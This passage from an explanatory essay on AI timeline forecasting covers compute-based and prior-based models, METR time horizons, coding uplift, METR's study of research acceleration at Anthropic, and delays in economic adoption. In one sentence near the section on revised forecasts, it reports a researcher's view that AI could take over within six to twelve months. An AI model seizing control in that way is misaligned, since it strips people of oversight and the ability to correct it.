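Davidson's best guess was that AGI would need 10,000 times more effective compute than AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. Crossing that gap would take nearly six years if effective compute grew fivefold a year, or two years if it grew a hundredfold a year. He thought growth would probably exceed fivefold by then and could reach a hundredfold.

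Davidson estimated that research would go about 1.3 times as fast once AI had automated 20% of its cognitive tasks, and 1.8 times as fast at 40%. The bottleneck formula gives slightly lower figures, 1.25 and 1.67, when no task can substitute for another and people move to the remaining tasks. In his simulations, automation made the period between 20% and 100% automation about two and a half times shorter. According to Astral Codex Ten, this extended model gave a median of 2043 for AGI, ten years earlier than without the feedback.

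Surprisingly, for a given difficulty of AGI, a larger gap between partly capable AI and AGI makes AGI arrive sooner in the model. A larger gap means that AI able to do 20% of tasks arrives earlier, so it has more time to speed up the rest of the work. When Davidson adjusted the model so that this period was two years shorter, AGI came three years later. AI that falls well short of AGI can therefore greatly affect when AGI arrives, even before it has changed the wider economy much.

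The loop is also the most speculative part of the model. Davidson noted that twice as many researchers do less than twice as much, because they duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. Phil Trammell goes further in a July 2026 report included in *The future of AI*, Epoch AI's list of its forecasting work, arguing that even millions of virtual researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up the work and combining the results, and that models of an intelligence explosion leave this out. In an earlier article on the list, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill call for experiments, arguing that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realise.

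### Counting the years of failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asks what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and have since learned only how much effort researchers have made and that they have not yet built AGI. Here AGI means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The model uses no information about brains, and its simplest version also uses none about computers.

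A forecast based on past failures starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Each year of research counts as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster chooses *p*, the chance of success in the first year, and lowers the estimate after each failure.

A starting chance of 1 in 300 is treated as if the forecaster had already seen 300 imaginary years, one of them successful. After *m* real years of failure, there has been one success in *m* + 300 years, so the chance for the next year is 1/(*m* + 300). For any *p*, it is 1/(*m* + 1/*p*). The chance of success within the next *n* years follows in four steps:

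1. The chance of failure next year is 1 − 1/(*m* + 1/*p*), which equals (*m* + 1/*p* − 1)/(*m* + 1/*p*).
2. After that failure, *m* is one higher, so the chance of failing again the year after is (*m* + 1/*p*)/(*m* + 1/*p* + 1).
3. Multiplying the chances for all *n* years cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (*m* + 1/*p* − 1)/(*m* + 1/*p* + *n* − 1).
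4. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

*n* / (*m* + 1/*p* + *n* − 1)

Researchers have now tried for 70 years without success. The chance of success in the next ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%, if *p* = 1/300, and 10/179, or 5.6%, if *p* = 1/100.

Laplace would have set *p* at 1/2, to represent complete ignorance. Davidson rejects this because it implies a 91% chance that researchers would have built AGI within their first ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, and anyone in 1956 could have known this. He calls his approach "semi-informative" because it chooses *p* using this sort of general knowledge but no details about AI.

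He looked for guidance in four comparisons:

- *Ambitious goals of established sciences.* Davidson lists 11 that researchers achieved, in a median of 75 years. Allowing for the failures missing from such a list, he suggests about 1/300, or 1/50 for an optimist.
- *Other technologies that scientists are now trying to build.* If every such project had a high chance of success, the world would see far more transformative inventions than it does. This suggests less than 1/100.
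- *Inventions that transformed work and society.* There have been perhaps two in history, which suggests less than 1/130.
- *Famous mathematical conjectures.* Mathematicians have historically solved about one in 170 of the open ones each year.

Davidson considers all four arguments weak and the last one the least informative. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate.

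The result also depends on the start date, which determines how many failures to count. Davidson considers 1956 the natural choice but also tests 2000, when as much computing power as a human brain's first became affordable, and 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols. The table applies his formula to the ten years after 2026.

| First-year chance (*p*) | Start in 1650 | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 |
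|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 1/300 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1/100 | 2.1% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1/50 | 2.3% | 7.8% | 11.8% |

When *p* is small, the start date makes little difference, because someone who expected a long wait learns little from a few decades of failure. With *p* at 1/300, seventy years without AGI reduce the yearly chance only to 1 in 370. The model's most useful lesson is probably that researchers' failure to build AGI so far is not a strong reason to think it is far away, unless one already expected it to take centuries.

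A trial can also be defined as a fixed percentage increase in the total work that AI researchers have done, or in the computation used for the largest AI systems, instead of a year. Many trials then happen in a short time when either grows quickly. In 2021, Davidson's central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computation. He combined all three, allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave probabilities from 1% to 18% by 2036.

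The model's serious weakness is that it ignores how good AI has become. If we count years and set *p* to 1/300, the chance of AGI is 3.2% in the decade after 1956 and 2.6% in the decade after 2026, because the model counts only the failures in between. Davidson acknowledged this weakness in 2021, when he thought it made the near-term chances too high because AI was so far from AGI. Now that AI can prove major theorems and write most kinds of software, the same omission makes them too low. The model is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about current AI, but most people who need a forecast know more than that.

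### Comparing the models

Epoch AI compared these two models with three others and asked its staff how much they trusted each one. The comparison is a few years old and uses Cotra's original figures.

| Model | Basis | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Staff weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Computation needed and affordable | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | Effort without success since 1956 | 11% | 20% | After 2100 | 0.28 |
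| Phase transitions | How often the economy has moved to a much faster way of growing | 8% | 21% | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights | Share of the necessary discoveries already made | 8% | 15% | After 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | When a computer could simulate a scanned human brain | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |

The weighted average had a median of 2089, but the staff disagreed widely about the weights. One staff member gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83 and semi-informative priors 0.08, while another gave them 0.42 and 0.50. Epoch AI warns that the models also define their milestones differently and that the average depends heavily on how they are combined. If only the two leading models are used, the chance of transformative AI by 2050 is 29% with equal weights and 44% with weights of ten to one.

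The models that use details about AI gave much earlier dates than those that rely on general historical patterns. Epoch AI attributes this to the historical models assigning more probability to AGI needing several unforeseen discoveries. Forecasts from individuals and groups were earlier still, with a weighted median of 2045. Those forecasters probably relied mostly on recent progress, which none of the five models measured directly. So far, events have fit the earlier dates better, but it is too early to tell from them how much probability to assign to an unforeseen obstacle.

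Forecasters still use parts of Cotra's and Davidson's work. Sarma and colleagues report that models based on computing power now put their central dates in the 2030s, and they want independent researchers to test these models as rigorously as climate models. Effective compute and the feedback from automated research remain central to newer models, including Epoch AI's GATE. GATE also keeps the brain-based estimate of the training requirement. The AI Futures Model keeps the feedback, but instead of comparing AI with brains, it uses the tasks AI can already do to estimate how far AI still has to go.

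## How is a timeline extrapolated from what AI systems can already do?

To extrapolate from what AI can already do, a forecaster needs a measure of AI's abilities, a record of how fast that measure has been rising, and the level at which AI would reach the milestone being forecast. The best-known measure is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, regardless of how long the AI takes.

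### How METR measures a time horizon

METR works in three steps:

1. *Time people on the tasks.* Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR pays them extra for speed or success. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful people's times.
2. *Fit a success curve for each AI model.* The model attempts the same tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its chance of success at each length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the chance falls to one half. The 80% time horizon is shorter, because the model is more reliable on shorter tasks.
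3. *Fit a trend across models.* METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates and calculates how long a doubling takes.

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of 50 minutes. The horizon had doubled more than ten times in six years, or about once every seven months. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The longest 80% horizon at that time was 3.1 hours.

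The gap between those two figures shows how quickly success falls off. A common formula for such a curve is

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)*

where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a single model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. Then *b* is about 0.84, and the formula gives these chances.

| Time a skilled person needs | Model's chance of success |
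|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3.1 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours (two working days) | 50% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 32% |

An employer who could accept a 50% failure rate would give this model two-day tasks, but an employer who could accept only a 1% failure rate would give it four-minute tasks. The four-minute figure is rough because a fitted curve is least reliable at its ends.

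Estimates of the longest horizons are also rough, because METR has few long tasks. METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, and METR cautioned that measurements near 16 hours are noisy. Tasks cost more to build and check as they get longer, and *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* warned, when the record was still 12 hours, that the task set would soon be unable to measure the best models. The task lengths are also biased because they exclude people who gave up or ran out of time, so the lengths of the hardest tasks reflect the more capable workers.

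### From hours to a date

Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI will be able to automate software engineering when its 80% horizon reaches a working year, or 2,000 hours. The time this takes is

*months = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)*

Going from 3.1 hours to 2,000 hours is a 645-fold increase, or 9.3 doublings. This takes 37 months at one doubling every four months, or 65 months at one every seven. Counting from May 2026, the increase would be complete in June 2029 at the faster rate and October 2031 at the slower one.

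Time horizons have doubled every seven months on average since 2019, but they have grown faster since 2024. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5. METR's revised task set showed a faster trend than the old one, and new models had kept up with it. The faster pace may not last, because part of it probably came from companies using a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, and that share can't grow forever.

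The target is even harder to choose. Nobody knows what horizon a model needs before a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to that milestone. Kokotajlo lowered his target from three years to one in the same update, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change brings the date forward by only six months. But at the same rate, a target of one working month would take 23 months to reach, and a target of ten years would take 51.

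The calculation also assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Later doublings might be easier, since an engineer who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the 9.3 doublings take 25 months instead of 37. Infinitely many doublings would take 40 months in total (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on), so the horizon would become infinite in September 2029.

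The original timeline model behind AI 2027 gave considerable weight to a curve of this shape. In a long critique in June 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal objected that neither theory nor past data gave much support for the curve, and that it produced early dates almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. The choice of the accelerating curve also largely determines the date in the example above. If today's horizon were 3.1 minutes instead of 3.1 hours, AI would reach a working-year horizon two years later with a steady four-month doubling time, but only seven months later with the accelerating curve.

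Lifland did not fully trust that model either. Its forecast for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder, was December 2028, but he moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for mistakes he had not found. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date.

### Extrapolating uplift

In August 2026, these problems led the AI Futures Project to prefer a different measure, *uplift*, which is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a given kind of work. Engineers with an uplift of 2 finish their coding twice as fast as they would without AI. The forecasters find it easier to say what uplift an automated coder would provide than what time horizon it would have.

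The simplest version of the method extrapolates uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that coding uplift at the leading company was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. With a start date of August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

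The next table changes one of these estimates at a time.

| Change | Doublings needed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 1.04 | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| Present uplift is 1.5 | 5.2 | October 2028 |
| Present uplift is 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 10 | 3.2 | December 2027 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |
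| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 8 months | 4.2 | June 2029 |

The required uplift affects the arrival date least, which supports the forecasters' choice of method. Present uplift matters a great deal if it is close to 1, because then most of the growth is still to come. Errors in present uplift and doubling time can also add up. The automated coder arrives in January 2027 if present uplift is 4 and the doubling time is two months, but in July 2032 if present uplift is 1.04 and the doubling time is eight months.

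### What people report and what trials measure

Some evidence supports each end of that range. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, average coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore rose twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo thought the staff were probably exaggerating, but pointed out that this would explain the growth only if they exaggerated more each time. He still used a doubling time of five months, partly because he trusted the judgement of Lifland and Greenblatt, who suspected that growth was slower. He also corrected for Mythos Preview, which was so far above the company's usual trend that it made recent growth look faster than it was.

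METR's trials have found much less. In the first, in 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had sped them up. A later trial found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thinks these are probably too low. It explained why in a note that appears in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and they are likely to benefit most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered. And it could not reliably time developers who had several AI agents working at once, which is now common.

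The surveys also have faults. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People may also confuse speed with value. When METR surveyed people who use AI tools, they typically said that their work had become three times faster but only 1.4 to 2 times more valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

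A third approach starts from how much code people produce. By mid-2026, Anthropic's contributors were producing about eight times as much code as before. Programming is only part of a researcher's job, so the productivity gain for the whole job must be smaller. Under a standard assumption about how the parts combine, it is 8 raised to the power of coding's share of the work, or 2 if coding is a third of the job and 2.8 if it is half. The result depends very little on how easily coding can replace the other parts. But it treats every line of code as equally useful, and engineers may write much more code when doing so takes almost no effort.

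An uplift of about 2 was a reasonable estimate for mid-2026, though the evidence could not exclude 1.3 or 4. The trials mostly show that people's impressions of their own speed are unreliable. They are weaker evidence about staff at a leading AI company, who use better models and have far more computing power to run them.

### The full AI Futures Model

The simple uplift calculation leaves out the effect of AI on the speed of AI research. The full AI Futures Model includes this effect through a feedback loop like the one in Davidson's 2023 model, but it separates two ways AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. AI takes over coding tasks, which lets the company write and run more experiments. It also develops *research taste*, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running.

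The forecasters use estimates of current uplift and how fast it is growing to calculate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. They can do the same with time horizons or the leading company's revenue, and each forecaster decides how much weight to give each method. They then run the simulation thousands of times with different inputs to produce a distribution of dates.

Even a model this detailed leaves things out. In August the forecasters added the time it takes to train a new AI model with better algorithms, and this made the very fastest intelligence explosions less likely. Lifland also suspects that shortages of good training data will cause delays that the forecasting model doesn't include, because it assumes that data improve in step with algorithms. With Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he cut to 60% to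 allow for unknown problems.

The forecasts have changed quickly. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August their medians were November 2027 and January 2030. A forecaster who keeps moving in the same direction has probably been reacting too slowly to the evidence. But in 2025 both had moved their dates later, so a reader in April could not have been sure which way the next change would go.

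### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Much of the uncertainty arises because outsiders can't see how AI companies work. Anthropic partly removed this obstacle in 2026 by letting METR study its research from the inside. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees worked on the study for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

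METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

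Other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that reading hard to defend.

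The choice of benchmarks may explain some of the rest. In the spring, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* noted that Mythos Preview showed about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but was roughly on trend on Epoch AI's. This is probably because Anthropic's index includes more programming and long tasks for AI agents, while Epoch AI's depends more on advanced mathematics. If so, the acceleration was strongest in the skills that matter most for AI research.

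An acceleration can also have causes other than AI doing research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of an acceleration in three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR tentatively guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic by October 2026, although other causes probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic.

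Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Some public evidence supports the estimate that the pace of progress doubled, but accepting the claim that AI caused most of that increase requires trusting METR's judgement.

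### How much faster would researchers have to work?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She now works at METR but did not take part in the study. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training computation. If only the algorithms have sped up, they must be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast for progress as a whole to double. (A factor of 3 is right if algorithms used to supply half of all progress, and 2.5 if they supplied two-thirds.) To allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up came from AI, she uses 2 to 3.
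2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of chips grows as before, labour uplift must be the *square* of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more uplift to keep up the new pace. After several months, the required uplift might be about 10.

This is close to what Anthropic's staff say. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, they used emoji to report how much the latest model had sped up their own work, and the reported uplift reached 12 in October. Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to researchers having ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. That is a larger gain than turning each researcher into a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

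### Why the forecast moved to 2027

METR's estimate contradicted the AI Futures Model. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the estimate implies progress is 1.7 times faster because of AI, which is roughly 80% of the measured increase. Their previous forecast, published less than three months earlier, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026, even in Kokotajlo's version, which was the most aggressive. The acceleration was about five months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027, after a year in which events had seemed to lag behind it.

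According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times alongside Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report.

The forecasters responded by estimating the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several new ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
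|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each extra point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple feedback model by Tom Davidson | During 2027, if better software alone can sustain the feedback |
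| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these calculations simply extend a trend and leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their authors consider them cautious in that respect. The self-reported figures may err in the other direction. The forecasters weighed all of them and chose 2027, giving METR's report more weight than any other source.

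The methods agree closely, but they are not independent. Several use data from Anthropic, either directly or through METR, so if the company is unusual or its staff overestimate their uplift, those dates will all be too early. The last method is also weak because it keeps only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, and these were very unlikely under the model. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later, because the remaining runs had slower growth between the two points.

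To reach even odds that the acceleration had reached 1.7, someone who took the 4% probability literally would need evidence 24 times more likely if it had than if it had not. METR's published figures range from 1.1 to 2.9, so they are hardly that decisive. But the forecasters had good reasons not to take the 4% literally. They knew that their model was incomplete, and a surprise this large is a reason to think it was wrong. They considered several explanations for the failure and could not decide between them.

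Other people changed their timelines similarly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. These changes add little evidence when people are responding to the same report.

### Labour or computing power?

Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the newsletter Beyond Imitation, first endorsed METR's findings and then changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but doubts that AI labour was the main cause. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training models but not in the computation used for experiments, which Cotra's calculation assumes stayed on its old trend.

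He thinks that assumption is very unlikely to be true. When researchers become more productive, each of them can make use of more chips, so a sensible company would give them more. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's to estimate the effect:

*speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45*

Doubling experiment compute makes software progress 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast. Training compute also contributes to progress, so overall progress becomes about 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. If Anthropic increased its experiment compute in proportion to AI uplift, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half. Under Cotra's simpler assumptions, doubling experiment compute would halve the labour uplift researchers need, from about 10 to about 5.

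The forecast could change considerably depending on whether research sped up because of AI or because the company moved more chips into it. AI that speeds up research can keep improving, and each improvement speeds up the next. A company can move chips from other uses into research only until it runs out of chips to move, so that acceleration would fade unless the company bought chips faster. But if the extra chips are worth using because of AI's help, it makes sense to give AI some of the credit for them. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how its experiment compute has grown.

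Tadepalli also tests the reported uplift by asking what researchers would give up to keep it. In Greenblatt's formula, a sevenfold uplift would make up for losing 91% of experiment compute, because 7^0.55 × 0.09^0.45 is about 1. If a team's speed rises with the square root of its size, the uplift would also make up for losing 98% of the researchers. He doubts that anyone at Anthropic would make either trade.

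OpenAI has asked its researchers a question of this kind. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its members, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 10–12% faster. However, GPT-5.2 was already a useful research tool, so the uplift compared with having no AI must be higher. Tadepalli agrees that the true figure is above 1.3 but thinks it is far below 7. People may also exaggerate when asked for a multiple. For example, someone who reports being "12 times" as productive might hesitate to claim an improvement of 1,100%.

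The question about trade-offs is better than the emoji polls because it makes people compare AI with things whose value they know. But researchers may struggle to imagine working with a tenth of their chips, and answers from OpenAI's staff can't show how much Anthropic's models help Anthropic. The true value probably lies between the two results, but they are too far apart to help much in choosing a date.

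Tadepalli's other reason for doubt is Google DeepMind's recent success. Many observers, including him, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to stay ahead because they had better internal models to do their research. But DeepMind's Gemini 4 models caught up, although the company's published results on automated research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. This suggests that AI uplift has not yet determined which company leads. It is weaker evidence about the pace of the whole industry, and Tadepalli acknowledges that DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind.

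### From AI research to other work

Even if METR and the AI Futures Project are right about AI research, they may be wrong about other kinds of work. The AI Futures Model treats matching top experts in virtually every kind of mental work as a further stage of AI research. In the model, once AI can do that research better than people, it soon learns to do the other jobs too. The project's forecasters therefore think AI could do all white-collar work within a year of the first superhuman AI researcher.

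Tadepalli points out that people who expect AGI much later usually reject this step. They think AI will need data from medicine, law, management and other fields, and that collecting it takes time however clever the researchers are. Cotra's earlier argument about the lawyer is the natural reply, since a superhuman AI researcher might invent methods for learning a new job from very few examples. Tadepalli thinks a bottleneck is plausible in work without clear right answers, but he has not reached a firm view.

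METR's study can't show which of these positions is right, because it measured progress on well-specified tasks inside an AI company. Someone who expected AI to become superb at AI research and then get stuck on planning weddings or running hospitals has no reason to change their mind. A better test would be to give successive models an unfamiliar job outside software and record how many examples each needs to do it reliably. If that number fell as quickly as time horizons have risen, the short gap in the AI Futures Project's forecast would look much more likely.

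## How long after capable AI does the economy change?

Even if AI could do every office job in 2028, it would not do them all that year, because firms would need time to adopt it and reorganise around it. A forecast of when the economy will change has to add this delay to the date when AI becomes capable enough, and the delay may be as uncertain as the date.

Adding the median delay to the median arrival date of capable AI gives the wrong median date for economic change. Suppose a forecaster thinks capable AI is equally likely to arrive in 2030, 2035 or 2050, and the economy is equally likely to take 5, 10 or 30 years to change afterwards. The medians are 2035 and 10 years, which add up to 2045. But the nine possible combinations range from 2035 to 2080, and their median is 2055. It is later than 2045 because both estimates have long tails.

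Forecasters estimate the interval from the history of earlier technologies, from economists' judgement, from simulations, and from the prices that investors pay for bonds.

### What slows firms down

Electricity took about 40 years to have its main effect on productivity, and computers were not much quicker. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that the microprocessor appeared in 1971, but people bought only 20 million personal computers in 1990. Electric lighting and the home computer each took about 30 years to reach half of households.

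Much of the delay comes from having to reorganise work. If an insurance claim passes through six departments and AI speeds up one of them, the customer hardly notices. To gain more, the insurer has to redesign the whole process, move or retrain its staff and connect software bought over decades. Power stations, data centres and robot factories also take years to build. Regulation can keep people in a job regardless of what AI can do, as it might for judges and lawyers.

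Trust and liability may cause the longest delays. Suppose a serious mistake in a contract costs a law firm $1 million, and having a lawyer check each contract costs $500. The firm should stop checking only when it is confident that AI makes fewer than one such mistake in 2,000 contracts. To be 95% confident, it would need to see about 6,000 contracts in a row without a serious mistake. A firm that handles 600 a year would need ten years, even if the AI was reliable from the start. Firms could shorten this by pooling their records, but each new model would partly reset the count. Inference Magazine expects people to remain liable for what AI does, and therefore predicts "a promotion for everyone" to managing teams of AI agents.

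### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. A firm that pays its staff to redesign their work is investing, much as if it were building a factory, but national accounts mostly leave out this kind of investment. They record the wages but no matching output, so productivity seems to fall. When the new way of working starts to raise output, productivity seems to jump, because the accounts left out the earlier investment. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this dip and recovery the *productivity J-curve*.

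The table shows an invented firm with 100 workers, each of whom produces one unit a year before AI arrives.

| Year | Workers busy reorganising | Output per remaining worker | Measured output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 5 | 1.0 | 95 | −5% |
| 2 | 10 | 1.0 | 90 | −5% |
| 3 | 10 | 1.1 | 99 | +10% |
| 4 | 5 | 1.2 | 114 | +15% |
| 5 | 0 | 1.3 | 130 | +14% |

After three years the firm looks slightly less productive than at the start, although it is well on the way to a 30% gain.

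The J-curve is a convenient excuse for a forecast that hasn't come true, because weak productivity figures are consistent with both unmeasured investment and a technology that has no effect. It is persuasive only if there is separate evidence that firms are reorganising. Most firms that use AI confine it to one or two functions, so there is probably little unmeasured investment so far. Data centres don't support the argument either, because national accounts count them as investment.

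### Why AI might spread faster

Sarma and colleagues give two reasons not to assume that AI will take as long as electricity did to change the economy. First, people could use ChatGPT without wiring their buildings, and it had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Second, sufficiently capable AI could help with its own deployment. An essay in Inference Magazine makes a similar point. When it appeared, firms needed specialists to build the software around a model, but the essay predicted that most of these difficulties would shrink as models became able to work on their own for longer.

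Fast sign-ups for chatbots are weak evidence that the economy will change quickly, because opening a chatbot is much easier than redesigning an insurance company. AI's help with deployment could matter far more, but it speeds up only some of the work. If a change takes a firm four years of planning and programming, three years of construction and three years of waiting for permits, AI that does the planning and programming ten times faster cuts the total from 10 years to 6.4. To shorten it much further, AI would have to speed up construction and permitting. New firms can skip the reorganisation by designing themselves around AI, but they still need permits, premises and customers who trust them.

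Inference Magazine estimated that AI would add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual economic growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end. Most economists expect much less.

### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants took eight hours on average to complete the survey. A Marginal Revolution post, *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), called the results "the best set of estimates we have".

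The survey separates what AI will be able to do from what will happen to the economy. Participants first gave probabilities for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios of AI's abilities in 2030 that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also used. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance software job that takes a person five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today.

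On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters put the rapid scenario at 13% and the public put it at 18%.

These expectations barely affected their economic forecasts. The median forecast in every group was US growth of about 2.5% a year up to 2030, compared with a recent average of 2.4%. Economists also gave 2.5% for the late 2040s, which is higher than most official forecasts but far from a transformation.

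The participants then forecast the economy if the rapid scenario comes true. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62% in early 2026.

| Group | Yearly growth, 2025–29 | Yearly growth, 2045–49 | 10th to 90th percentile, 2045–49 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% | 55% |
| AI experts | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% | 54% |
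| Superforecasters | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% | 55% |
| Public | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% | 58% |

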